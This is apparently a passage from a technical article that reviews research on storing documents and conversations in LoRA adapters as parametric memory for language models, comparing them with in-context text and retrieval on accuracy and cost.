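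A developer could also give each paper its own adapter, but then the system has to choose one for every question, which brings back the search problem that parametric memory was supposed to avoid. Separate adapters beat a single adapter for all 15 papers when the system always chose correctly, but they did worse than the single adapter when it chose by comparing the text of the question with the papers, as a retrieval system would. Merging the three most likely adapters recovered most of the loss. However, scores fell steadily as Back and colleagues combined more adapters, even when every one of them was relevant.

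### The Parametric Memory Law

Xu and colleagues looked for a formula that connects rank, length and recall. Their adapter had to make the model reproduce a text word for word in response to a fixed prompt. They used text from a benchmark of long documents and replaced between none and all of its tokens with random ones, which let them vary how guessable it was. They measured the loss reduction $\Delta\mathcal{L}$, the average loss per token before training minus the average after it, and found that it followed

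$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(r,\ell) = C\,r^{\alpha}\,\ell^{-\beta} + b$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\ell$ is the number of tokens to memorise. $C$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the text. Xu and colleagues call this the Parametric Memory Law.

According to the formula, doubling the rank multiplies the first term by $2^\alpha$, and doubling the length divides it by $2^\beta$. To keep the same loss reduction for a text twice as long, a developer has to multiply the rank by $2^{\beta/\alpha}$. If an adapter stored a fixed number of bits per parameter and spread them evenly over the text, both exponents would be 1, and a text twice as long would need twice the rank.

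The formula accounts for more than 98% of the variation in every setting, and for 98.7% with Llama and 98.3% with Qwen when a single set of constants covers all the mixtures of real and random text. However, the researchers fitted and checked it on the same runs, so the close fit doesn't prove that it predicts new ones. The formula also can't hold for every rank, because it grows without limit as $r$ rises, while the loss can't fall by more than its starting value.

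Xu and colleagues therefore left out all runs with a final loss of 0.69 or lower, in which the model had learned the text well. The law describes how an adapter approaches memorisation, so a developer who wants to know what rank makes recall reliable has to extrapolate beyond it.

### One improbable token

The cut-off of 0.69 comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token with the highest probability. If the right token has a probability above 0.5, no other token can have a higher one, so the model will write it. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$.

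This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A token with a probability of 0.4 is still the most likely if the next most likely token has 0.3. Below 0.5, whether a token is the most likely depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, which the loss doesn't measure.

The condition also applies to each token separately, and an average can hide a failure. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.1. The average loss is

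$$\frac{99 \times 0.01005 + 2.303}{100} \approx 0.033$$

which is far below 0.69 and looks like nearly perfect memory. But the other tokens share a probability of 0.9 at the weak position. Unless that splits among at least nine of them, with none above 0.1, a wrong token wins. The model then has to continue from its own mistake, a situation the training loss never measures, because it always supplies the correct earlier tokens. Teacher-forced tests of knowledge edits have the same blind spot.

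Xu and colleagues observed this repeatedly. In some runs, both the average loss and the share of correct tokens were near zero. A few "stubborn" positions stayed below 0.5 even as the rank increased, and the first of them was usually close to where the model's recall broke down. In one set of tests, a single position caused 28% of first failures.

In a sentence about Ana, the token that is hardest to learn could easily be the one that matters. A language model can easily predict most of "Ana is allergic to peanuts" once it has her name and the first few words. "Peanuts" is the only part it has to learn about her, and it contributes only a fraction of the average loss.

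The threshold holds only for greedy decoding. If the model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, even the 99 good tokens in the example would all be correct only 37% of the time.

### Training only the tokens that need it

Ordinary training keeps raising the scores of tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. The size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. In the example, the 99 easy tokens together contribute $99 \times 0.01 = 0.99$ and the hard one contributes 0.9, so the easy tokens account for more than half of the total.

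Xu and colleagues' alternative, MemFT, counts only tokens whose loss is still above 0.69. A second version uses a softer threshold and concentrates on the text up to and shortly after the model's first mistake. For phone numbers, it also starts with a fifth of the entries and adds the rest in stages. The table shows some of the results, averaged over loads of different sizes. Scores are the percentage of phone numbers that were entirely correct and, for random text, the percentage of correct tokens.

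| Test | Rank | Ordinary training | MemFT, threshold only | MemFT, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 37.8 | 61.0 | 70.7 |
| Phone numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 59.3 | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| Phone numbers, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Random text, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 81.1 |
| Random text, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 33.1 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Random text, Qwen3-8B | 256 | 47.7 | 100.0 | 94.4 |

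The gains are large in four of the six rows, but with Qwen and phone numbers they are small enough to ignore. The paper states that both versions consistently beat ordinary training, but on random text with Llama the second version did worse at every rank from 10 upwards. The simple threshold is the safer choice, and it adds no settings to tune.

At rank 256, Qwen recalled fewer than half of the random tokens after ordinary training and all of them after the threshold version. The adapters were the same size, so this is more evidence that poor recall can come from the training rather than a lack of room.

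### Reciting a fact and using it

The exact-recall tests in this section use much the same wording as the training data. In PhoneBook, the model trains on "What is the phone number of Jane Doe?" and later has to answer the same question. The test doesn't check whether the model can name the person a number belongs to, or tell which of two people has the same area code as a third.

In a small test, Xu and colleagues measured whether a model could apply a rule as well as recall examples of it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the rule $3x + 5y + 7$, giving only the inputs and the result. At rank 16, the model recalled the examples perfectly after both ordinary training and MemFT, but on new pairs of numbers it was right only 41% of the time after ordinary training and 54% after MemFT. Each score is based on 100 questions, so the difference at a single rank could be chance, but MemFT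 scored higher at all five ranks.

In Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, fine-tuned models failed to reverse facts about fictional celebrities. The experiments concern fine-tuning in general and help explain the gap. When a model had to choose a name to follow a description, it always chose one it had seen in that position during training, whatever the description said. It had learned which words follow others, the only thing the loss function measures, and had not simply forgotten the celebrities.

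Fine-tuning failed less completely when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues built a second data set covering 110 categories of animals and objects and their properties, and replaced the words with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Fine-tuning alone on this data set led to better-than-chance answers on reversed facts. If the training text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second statement gives the model another way to connect eagles to birds. Ana's messages might help in the same way, because someone who lives in Porto will also mention its streets, trains and weather.

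Placing the documents in the context still worked better overall, but both approaches did poorly when the only fact the documents gave about a category was the larger group it belongs to. The context approach was also at a disadvantage in these tests, because the researchers included only an eighth of the documents from their largest data sets to avoid interference in long inputs. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions and only one model, which is now old.

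Their remedy is to add model-written reversals and inferences to the training data. This adds no information beyond the documents, but it turns implied facts into sentences that the adapter can learn directly. For Ana, the training text would include "Ana shouldn't eat satay" and "A restaurant near Ana's home is in Porto." Whoever writes these sentences has to guess which consequences she will ask about, and every sentence that mentions Porto becomes wrong when she moves again.

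## A low-rank adapter against the open book

Putting a document in the context window is simpler than training an adapter on it. Back and colleagues compared the two methods on stories and articles. With both of their 8-billion-weight models, the full text scored higher than any adapter alone, by more than 25 points on one of the two tests. Some combinations of text and adapters scored higher still, but part of that gain probably comes from learning how to answer rather than from remembering the document. An adapter does shorten the input, but by a rough estimate, this makes up for the training only after a hundred or more questions about the same text.

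### Stories, articles and how the model got them

NarrativeQA contains questions about whole stories. People wrote the questions from summaries, so an answer can depend on events far apart in the text. Back and colleagues picked 40 stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens and scored the answers with ROUGE-L. The score is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, with points taken off for missing and extra words. If the reference is "Porto", the answer "Porto" scores 100 and "Ana lives in Porto" scores 40.

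QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long articles. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. The researchers used all 115 articles in QuALITY's validation set.

The simplest parametric memory was a single rank-16 adapter trained on the whole document. In a second setup, each document was cut into overlapping pieces, of 2,048 tokens for stories and 768 for articles, and a separate rank-4 adapter was trained on each piece. For each question, a search model compared the question with the pieces, and the system either attached the adapter of the best match or merged the adapters of the three best matches. In the open-book conditions, the model got the full text or retrieved passages, with or without adapters.

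These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Memory | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.08 | 32.01 |
| One adapter | 27.05 | 42.42 |
| One adapter, trained to imitate a model that has the text | 29.07 | 30.21 |
| Best-matching adapter | 19.95 | 37.83 |
| Three merged adapters | 22.42 | 42.42 |
| Full text | 33.81 | 70.20 |
| Retrieval | 29.20 | 63.79 |
| Full text and one adapter | 35.39 | 64.12 |
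| Retrieval and one adapter | 32.18 | 42.42 (probably an error) |
| Full text and best-matching adapter | 33.62 | 58.69 |
| Retrieval and best-matching adapter | 25.03 | 47.26 |
| Full text and three merged adapters | 38.78 | 69.22 |
| Retrieval and three merged adapters | 35.55 | 60.34 |

On NarrativeQA, the single adapter improved on no memory by two thirds as much as the full text did. On QuALITY, it improved by about a quarter as much. The NarrativeQA figure is probably too high, because a model can raise its ROUGE-L score just by learning to answer in a few words. The QuALITY figure may be a little too low, because the adapter apparently made Llama worse at multiple-choice questions in general. Attaching it lowered Llama's score by 6 points even when the full article was in context.

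### Better readers gain more from the text

Qwen3-8B's results were similar to Llama-3.1-8B's. It scored 44.10 on QuALITY with one adapter and 72.89 with the full text. The two small models did not follow this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B scored 26.01 on QuALITY with the full article, barely better than guessing, and 29.86 with an adapter. Its NarrativeQA scores were nearly equal, at 24.52 with the text and 23.81 with the adapter.

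Going from the Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights to the one with 8 billion raised the QuALITY score by 26 points with the full text and by 11 points with one adapter. On NarrativeQA, the gains were 8 points with the full text and 1 point with the adapter. A stronger model gets more out of a text it can read, while an adapter seems to hold about as much for a weak model as for a strong one. If that pattern continues, the full text's lead over the adapter would be larger for today's leading models.

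### Do combinations win?

Back and colleagues conclude that an adapter paired with text outperforms the adapter, the full text or retrieval alone. Their own table supports this only for some combinations. Here is how many of the four models improved when the researchers added adapters to the full text:

| Added to the full text | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
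| Best-matching adapter | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Three merged adapters | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Only Llama-3.2-1B improved on QuALITY in the first two rows, and it was close to guessing anyway. Three merged adapters were the only addition that helped fairly reliably, adding 2 to 5 points on NarrativeQA. On QuALITY, Qwen3-1.7B gained almost 10 points with them and Qwen3-8B gained 3, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 1 point, which could be chance.

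Oddly, merging three small adapters helps a model that already has the whole text, while one larger adapter trained on all of it often hurts. Merging weakens each adapter's effect, so the merged adapters may disturb the model less while still teaching it how to answer. Adapters trained on an unrelated story would be a good control, because they could teach the answer style but not the plot.

The table's QuALITY scores for retrieval with one adapter are almost certainly wrong. For the four models they are 29.86, 42.42, 33.15 and 44.10, identical to those of the same adapters without any text. Retrieved passages would have changed at least some answers, and the NarrativeQA scores in the same row did change. Either someone copied the wrong numbers or the passages never reached the model. The latest version of the paper still has the duplicates, so these four scores are best ignored. The adapter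 trained by imitation also has the same QuALITY score, 30.21, for both Llama models, which may be coincidence.

Back and colleagues later added tests on documents of more than 100,000 tokens. On 20 documents from ∞Bench, Qwen3-8B scored 24.4 with one adapter, 30.9 with the full text, 32.8 with retrieval and 34.9 with the full text and three merged adapters. On 30 documents from LongBench v2, its accuracy was 30% with the adapters and 20% with the full text. These questions have four options, so 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The scores are also consistent with a test of only 30 questions, with nine right answers for the adapters and six for the full text. Some of the documents were longer than Qwen3-8B's context window as well. The LongBench v2 scores are therefore very weak evidence about which memory is better.

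### Wrong adapter, bad merge, split evidence

Splitting a document among several adapters leaves each with less to learn. This helped with invented phone numbers, as long as the system always picked the right adapter. On NarrativeQA, though, a single adapter beat the three merged ones with all four models, even though the split adapters had more training in total. A story of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens splits into 6 to 11 pieces, and each piece's adapter got 150 training steps, while the single adapter got 250 for the whole story.

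The system can pick the wrong adapter, because a question may share few words with the piece that answers it. Back and colleagues tried three other selection methods, Arrow, SpectR and LAG, which use the adapters' weights and the question's tokens instead of a separate search model. Arrow raised Qwen3-8B's NarrativeQA score with a single chosen adapter from 19.1 to 21.9, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's QuALITY score from 37.8 to 33.7. None of the three was better overall.

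Merging several candidates is a hedge against a wrong choice, but the adapters then interfere with one another, even when all of them are relevant. The simplest method averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. For three adapters, the result is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2+B_3}{3}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2+A_3}{3} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} B_iA_j$$

Only three of the nine products, $B_1A_1$, $B_2A_2$ and $B_3A_3$, come from training. The other six combine matrices from different adapters. Concatenation stacks the matrices to avoid these mixed products, giving $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3$. Yet concatenation did worst by far in a test on the introductions of machine-learning papers. The sum is three times as large as the average, and once the researchers scaled it down, concatenation did about as well as simple averaging. The size of the change apparently mattered more than the mixed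 products.

The main experiments use TIES, which resolves conflicts between adapters separately for each parameter. It first sets the smallest changes to zero. Suppose three adapters then change the same parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The positive changes are larger in total, so TIES drops the negative one and averages the others to +0.3, where a plain average would be +0.1. TIES was slightly better and steadier than averaging. DARE, which drops parameters at random, did worse, probably because it discards parts of the stored facts.

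The third difficulty is that the evidence may lie in several pieces. If a character makes a promise in the second piece of a story and breaks it in the ninth, no single adapter has been trained on both events. The results on QuALITY fit this explanation. Back and colleagues think the evidence there is more local, and three merged adapters matched the single adapter with Llama-3.1-8B and beat it with both Qwen models.

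Comparing the adapters with retrieval gives a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from choosing pieces and how much from storing them. Retrieval also has to choose pieces and can miss half of the evidence, but Llama-3.1-8B still scored 7 points more on NarrativeQA with retrieved text than with three merged adapters, and 21 points more on QuALITY. In the researchers' timing test, retrieval used the same search model and the same number of pieces as the adapters. If the main test used the same setup, most of the gap in scores comes from storing the pieces in adapters and merging them, and a better search wouldn't close it.

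### Parametric retrieval-augmented generation

Parametric retrieval-augmented generation applies the same idea to a whole collection of passages. A developer trains a small adapter for each passage in advance. The system then searches for the passages that best match a question, as usual, but attaches their adapters to the model instead of placing their text in the context. Earlier studies had reported that this worked better than ordinary retrieval. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, suspected that the scoring explained this result, because those studies used F1, which, like ROUGE-L, penalises long answers. One of their examples asked what a singer had fractured in an accident. The model with adapters answered "her nose" and got an F1 of 1.0. With the text in its context instead, the model added that she had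 also lost some teeth and got 0.33.

Tang and colleagues therefore had a judge model check only whether the right answer was present. The judge agreed with human raters on 96.7% of 300 answers. They used four sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia and wrote another 600 questions about news from 2025, which the models couldn't have seen in training. For the news questions, they skipped the search and supplied the correct passages. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

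| Model and questions | No memory | Text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Wikipedia | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wikipedia | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikipedia | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, news | 8.5 | 64.2 | 13.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news | 7.2 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 15.8 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 77.2 |

On the news questions, the adapters alone gave less than a tenth of the improvement the text did. Only these questions rule out prior knowledge, so they are the better test of memory. But each adapter had a rank of only 2 and was trained for just one pass, on one rewritten version of its passage and three question-answer pairs. Better-trained adapters would probably remember more. Tang and colleagues also added the adapters together without scaling them down, much like the concatenation that did worst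 in Back and colleagues' test.

The adapter and the text together beat the text alone in every row. To find out whether the adapters added knowledge or only practice at answering questions, the researchers trained a general adapter on 400 examples from many documents. They tested it on questions that require several facts, again with the correct passages in the context.

| Model and test | Text | Text and general adapter | Text and passage adapters |
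|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

Tang and colleagues write that the general adapter still falls short of the passage adapters, and conclude that the gains come mainly from knowledge of the documents. The passage adapters did lead by 8 to 10 points with the largest model. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the general adapter was 7 points better with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the two were practically equal with Llama.

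Another of their experiments also suggests that the adapters help through practice. They replaced all three retrieved passages with random ones and trained the adapters on those. Text and adapters together still did better than the text alone. The adapters had learned only irrelevant facts and can't have supplied the answers, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model less easily distracted. The training format may also contribute, because every training example placed the passage before the question. The model sees that format when it gets both text and adapters, but not when it has only the adapters.

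If an adapter adds knowledge, it should help most when little of the text is in the model's context. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on NarrativeQA stories and on LongHealth, a set of patient records. The researchers progressively removed each document's key-value cache and measured how much a rank-16 adapter for that document helped. The adapter made little difference while much of the cache remained, but helped more as the cache was heavily compressed or removed. An adapter may therefore be more useful when a document no longer fits in the context window than when it does.

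### When an adapter pays for itself

Back and colleagues also timed Llama-3.1-8B on 30 questions about one NarrativeQA story. Answering from the full text took by far the longest, because the model processed the entire story for every question. The single adapter was faster and had to load only once. Using several adapters was also faster than using the full text if they were already in the graphics processor's memory, but loading them from disk for each question slowed the system considerably.

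The software affected the times in ways that have nothing to do with memory. Without Flash Attention, a faster way of computing attention, the model took about twice as long to answer with an adapter as without one, although the prompt was the same. With Flash Attention it was faster with the adapter. More importantly, the timing left out the training. If training costs $C$, and a question costs $c_{\text{text}}$ with the full text and $c_{\text{adapter}}$ with the adapter, the adapter becomes cheaper after

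$$n = \frac{C}{c_{\text{text}} - c_{\text{adapter}}}$$

questions. A rough estimate can count everything in tokens read. Assume a story of 15,000 tokens and 8,000 training examples, which is what Back and colleagues' 250 steps of 32 come to. Assume also that an example has 100 tokens and that training on a token costs twice as much as reading one, because the model has to work backwards through its layers as well. Training then costs as much as reading 1.6 million tokens, and each question saves 15,000:

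$$n = \frac{8{,}000 \times 100 \times 2}{15{,}000} \approx 107$$

Prompt caching greatly increases the number of questions the adapter needs to break even. If the provider keeps the story's key-value cache and charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the first question is billed as 15,000 full-price tokens and each later one as 1,500. The adapter then breaks even after about 1,060 questions. With training examples of 500 tokens, it breaks even after about 530 questions without caching and about 5,300 with it. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the training questions.

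Retrieval is harder for the adapter to beat on price than the full text is. Three retrieved passages of 2,048 tokens each come to about 6,100 tokens, so without caching the adapter needs 260 questions to become cheaper than retrieval. With Llama-3.1-8B, it would still give worse answers.

But a cache has to stay in memory, and for this story it would take up about 2 GB with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 84 MB for a rank-16 adapter. An adapter therefore makes more sense when people ask about the same text at long intervals and a provider wouldn't keep the cache. It makes less sense for a large library. Tang and colleagues calculate that even a rank-2 adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up 6.7 MB per passage, or about 6 GB for 900 passages. They also found that swapping adapters on a busy server takes longer than reading the short passages.

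An adapter used alongside the text never recovers its training cost, because the model still has to read the text. An ordinary adapter also changes the keys and values the model computes for the story, so a cache made without it can't be reused, and a system that merges different adapters for each question would have to process the story again every time. *Activated LoRA* (2025) describes adapters that can reuse the base model's cache. In its tests on seven models, they produced their output 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary adapters after a prompt of 250 tokens, and over 20 times as fast for most models after the longest prompts. ELORA, a system by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, manages adapters and caches together in GPU memory, because a server needs an adapter and its matching cache at the same time.

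Under the same assumptions, the break-even point for Ana's 10,000 tokens of conversation is 160 questions without caching and about 1,600 with it. Unlike the text of a story, Ana's conversation keeps growing, and each time the developer retrains the adapter from scratch to include her latest messages, the count of questions restarts at zero.

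## Updating an adapter while the conversation continues

Training a new adapter after every message from Ana would take a lot of compute, so several methods keep training the same one as the conversation goes on. The best documented is TMEM, from June 2026. In its developers' tests, it beat a summary and a retrieval system, but the model could see the test question while choosing what to store. In an outside test, Qwen3-4B had to build the adapter without seeing the question, and it answered about 10% of the questions correctly.

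### From a full window to an updated adapter

Ren and colleagues designed TMEM as a parametric alternative to text memories such as MemAgent. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the conversation until the text reaches a set limit, which is 4,096 tokens for the LoCoMo benchmark and 12,288 for LongMemEval-S.
2. A prompt tells the model to write question-answer pairs about what it has read. It should write many pairs if the text is full of concrete facts and none if there is nothing to use.
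3. A short training run updates the adapter on those pairs, with five passes in batches of 16.
4. The system clears the text from the window, and the conversation goes on with the updated adapter attached.

Each update starts from the adapter that the last one left behind:

$$\Delta_{i+1} = \mathcal{T}(\Delta_i,\, a_i)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $a_i$ is the new set of pairs and $\mathcal{T}$ is the training run. A recursive summary has the same structure, with rewriting in place of training. A LongMemEval-S history of 115,000 tokens would trigger about nine updates. For Ana, one of the pairs from May might be "Where does Ana live?" and "Porto".

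### Why one matrix stays fixed

Ordinary LoRA training starts from a random $A$ and adjusts it together with $B$, but TMEM takes only a few steps per update and can't spend them searching for a good $A$. It computes $A$ from the original weights $W$ instead. The singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ splits $W$ into input directions, ranked by how strongly $W$ amplifies them. TMEM keeps the top six,

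$$A = \Sigma_6 V_6^\top$$

and trains only $B$. It adapts the feed-forward matrices of the last four layers, so an update to Qwen3-4B adjusts only about 530,000 numbers.

Ren and colleagues prove that this choice is better than a random one under a certain condition. Suppose $\Delta^*$ is the ideal change to a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, and a share $\rho$ of its squared size lies in the top $r$ directions. With the best possible $B$, the remaining errors are

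$$(1-\rho)\,\|\Delta^*\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(1-\frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}\Big)\|\Delta^*\|^2$$

for the computed $A$ and, on average, for a random one. With $r = 6$ and 2,560 inputs, a random $A$ captures 0.23% of the ideal change. The computed $A$ wins if $\rho$ is larger than that, which the researchers assume but don't measure.

In their tests, the computed $A$ raised the F1 score by 1.5 points on LoCoMo and 2.7 on LongMemEval-S. Training $A$ as well added less than 0.3. The computed $A$ also changes the size of the training steps, because the step in each direction grows with the square of that direction's singular value. The researchers used the same learning rate for both versions, so some of the gain may come from the size of the steps rather than their direction.

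### Rewarding useful pairs

What the adapter learns depends on which pairs the model writes, so Ren and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the model to write better ones, much as MemAgent's developers did for its notes. Each attempt includes updating the adapter, and when the final answer is good, training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, including the pairs. This favors useful pairs because they appear more often in successful attempts, without the algorithm tracing the reward back through the adapter's training.

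This training raised TMEM's F1 score by 5.1 points on LoCoMo and 4.9 on LongMemEval-S. The summary method gained 2.6 and 3.3 points from the same kind of training, and retrieval gained 2.8 and 3.3. The reward also improves how the model words its final answers, so better pairs can't explain all of TMEM's gain.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S

The version of LoCoMo that most studies use has ten conversations, each between two invented people. A model generated the conversations from character descriptions and timelines of events, and human annotators checked them. According to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), the conversations average 27 sessions and about 17,400 tokens. *ContextFact* (2026) counts 1,540 questions: 841 about a single fact, 321 about time, 282 that combine several pieces of evidence ("multi-hop") and 96 that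 also need general knowledge. Most studies leave out an additional set of trick questions.

These are Ren and colleagues' results before reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the F1 score, then the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Memory | LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B | LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B | LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-4B | LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No memory" | 23.3 / 8.3 | 18.5 / 3.1 | 5.3 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 |
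| Summary (MemAgent's method) | 20.7 / 11.5 | 24.3 / 15.9 | 36.5 / 23.2 | 31.7 / 17.4 |
| Retrieval (A-MEM) | 25.7 / 11.3 | 20.9 / 8.6 | 29.2 / 17.8 | 29.0 / 18.4 |
| TMEM | 25.7 / 15.4 | 26.8 / 20.2 | 41.2 / 25.5 | 41.9 / 25.4 |

TMEM did best or tied for best everywhere, and its lead on LongMemEval-S is large. It's less clear that this lead comes from storing memory in the weights. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B's adapter on summaries instead of question-answer pairs, the F1 score on LongMemEval-S fell to 35.4, about the same as the 36.5 for the method that keeps a summary in the context window. TMEM's advantage on this benchmark therefore seems to come from the question-answer format. The paper doesn't test the same pairs as text in the context window, which would have been the best control. Training on the raw conversation gave only 10.4, which agrees with Back and colleagues'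 poor results for raw text.

The baselines, including those in the appendix, also omit the full transcript, although LoCoMo's conversations would have fitted in both models' windows. The "no memory" model must have read at least part of the conversation, since Ren and colleagues attribute its high memory use to a growing raw context. Its LoCoMo score of 23.3 is also far above what a model of this size gets without the dialogue. But it never gave an exactly right answer on LongMemEval-S, so it can't replace a working full-transcript test.

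Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough substitute in *Locas*, where they tested similar models on LoCoMo with the whole dialogue in context. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, the F1 scores average about 33 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 30 for Qwen3-4B-Base, both above TMEM's 25.7 and 26.8. The prompts and model versions differ, so a gap of a few points proves little, but there's no sign that TMEM does better than keeping the whole conversation in context.

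The reported time and memory requirements are low. On LongMemEval-S with Qwen3-4B, TMEM took 6.6 seconds per question and 23 GB of GPU memory. The summary method took 5.1 seconds and 13 GB, and retrieval took 15.3 seconds and 13 GB.

### A memory built for one question

The prompt template in Ren and colleagues' appendix includes the test question, so the model can use it while writing the pairs, as MemAgent can while rewriting its notes. In one example, the test question is how much money a user earned at several markets. One of the pairs the model wrote contains a question about which other pairs are needed "to answer the market earnings question in this case".

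Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They rebuilt TMEM in two versions. One trains the adapter once per conversation without seeing any question, and the other trains a new adapter for every question. A judge model scored the answers, in percent:

| Model | LoCoMo, once | LoCoMo, per question | LongMemEval-S, once | LongMemEval-S, per question |
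|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4 | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 43.3 | 9.2 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 17.8 | 8.1 | 9.8 |

Without any memory, the three models scored between 1.1 and 3.9 on the LoCoMo questions. Qwen3-4B's adapter, which was trained only once, therefore stored some information, but not much.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the version trained once. On LoCoMo it got 31 training steps, while the version trained per question got 315, so the larger gap with Qwen3-4B reflects more training as well as seeing the question. Suri and Manocha also propose a rival method, which generates an adapter without any training at question time. Still, only the version trained once suits an assistant, because the other has to go back to the whole transcript for every question, as MemAgent does, and each adapter took 459 seconds to build in their setup. Ren and colleagues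 report 1.5 seconds for TMEM on LoCoMo, which is hard to reconcile with several rounds of writing and training.

### What the pairs leave out

Question-answer pairs lose information much as a summary does. If the model doesn't write a pair about Ana's allergy in June, the adapter never trains on the allergy, and the system has already cleared the text that mentioned it.

Even a correct question-answer pair can lose its meaning without the conversation around it. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the question is when a woman named Caroline passed her adoption interviews, and the stored answer is "Last Friday". In another, the question is what event she attended last Friday, and the answer is a council meeting. Neither pair includes the date of its session, which would show which Friday is meant. An adapter trained on such pairs may reproduce the words perfectly and still be useless for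 working out when anything happened.

TMEM should handle Ana's change of address better than SKIM, which would average the two cities. TMEM trains on the pairs in order, so "Porto" has a good chance of replacing "Lisbon". But the model won't learn from this training that she ever lived in Lisbon unless it also writes a pair about the move.

*Parameters as Agentic Memory* presents REMO, a method that tries to enrich the training text. REMO cuts the dialogue into overlapping windows, so a detail near the edge of one window also appears in the next. It then rewrites the windows from four angles, including one that connects separate turns and one that organises the memories as a network, and trains a LoRA adapter on the results. The paper reports better results on LoCoMo than retrieval or other learned memories, especially on questions about time, but its abstract gives no scores. Connecting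 turns in advance is a sensible remedy for adapters that can recite facts but not combine them, though, like Lampinen and colleagues' added inferences, it works only for connections that the model writes down in advance.

### Locas and TempLoRA

Other methods skip the writing and train directly on the conversation as the model reads it. TempLoRA trains a temporary adapter to predict the next token on one chunk of text after another. Lu and colleagues' Locas uses the same objective, but it leaves every existing matrix unchanged and trains a small feed-forward network added beside the original one in each layer. To give the new network a good start, Locas copies the input weights of the original network's units that respond most strongly to the text. The output weights start at zero, like $B$ in a LoRA adapter.

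The table shows F1 scores on LoCoMo for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Input and memory | Single fact | Multi-hop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 41.2 | 22.6 | 13.9 |
| Full dialogue and TempLoRA | 41.5 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
| Full dialogue and Locas | 47.6 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| No dialogue | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| TempLoRA alone | 6.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Locas alone | 8.2 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

Locas beat TempLoRA in every row, and with Qwen3-1.7B-Base it added only about a seventh as many parameters. But without the dialogue in the window, neither method reached 10 on multi-hop questions with either model. Locas added more points when the dialogue was in the window than when it wasn't, so it seems to help a model use text more than it replaces it.

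Lu and colleagues describe the scores without the dialogue as evidence that Locas retains facts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, more cautiously count the scores as support for compressing a context. They would want tests with rephrased questions, delays and conflicting facts before calling it a memory that an assistant could rely on. Their own experiment shows why predicting text better isn't enough. They gave Qwen3 models single sentences with invented access codes and trained a LoRA adapter for one step on each sentence. The correct code became more probable, but no model produced it in any of its 48 attempts.

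### What repeated updates do to other knowledge

With stronger training, the smallest of those models recalled 73% of the codes, but its score on unrelated questions fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. This is catastrophic forgetting, and any method that keeps training the model has to train it strongly enough to store the new fact without damaging its other answers.

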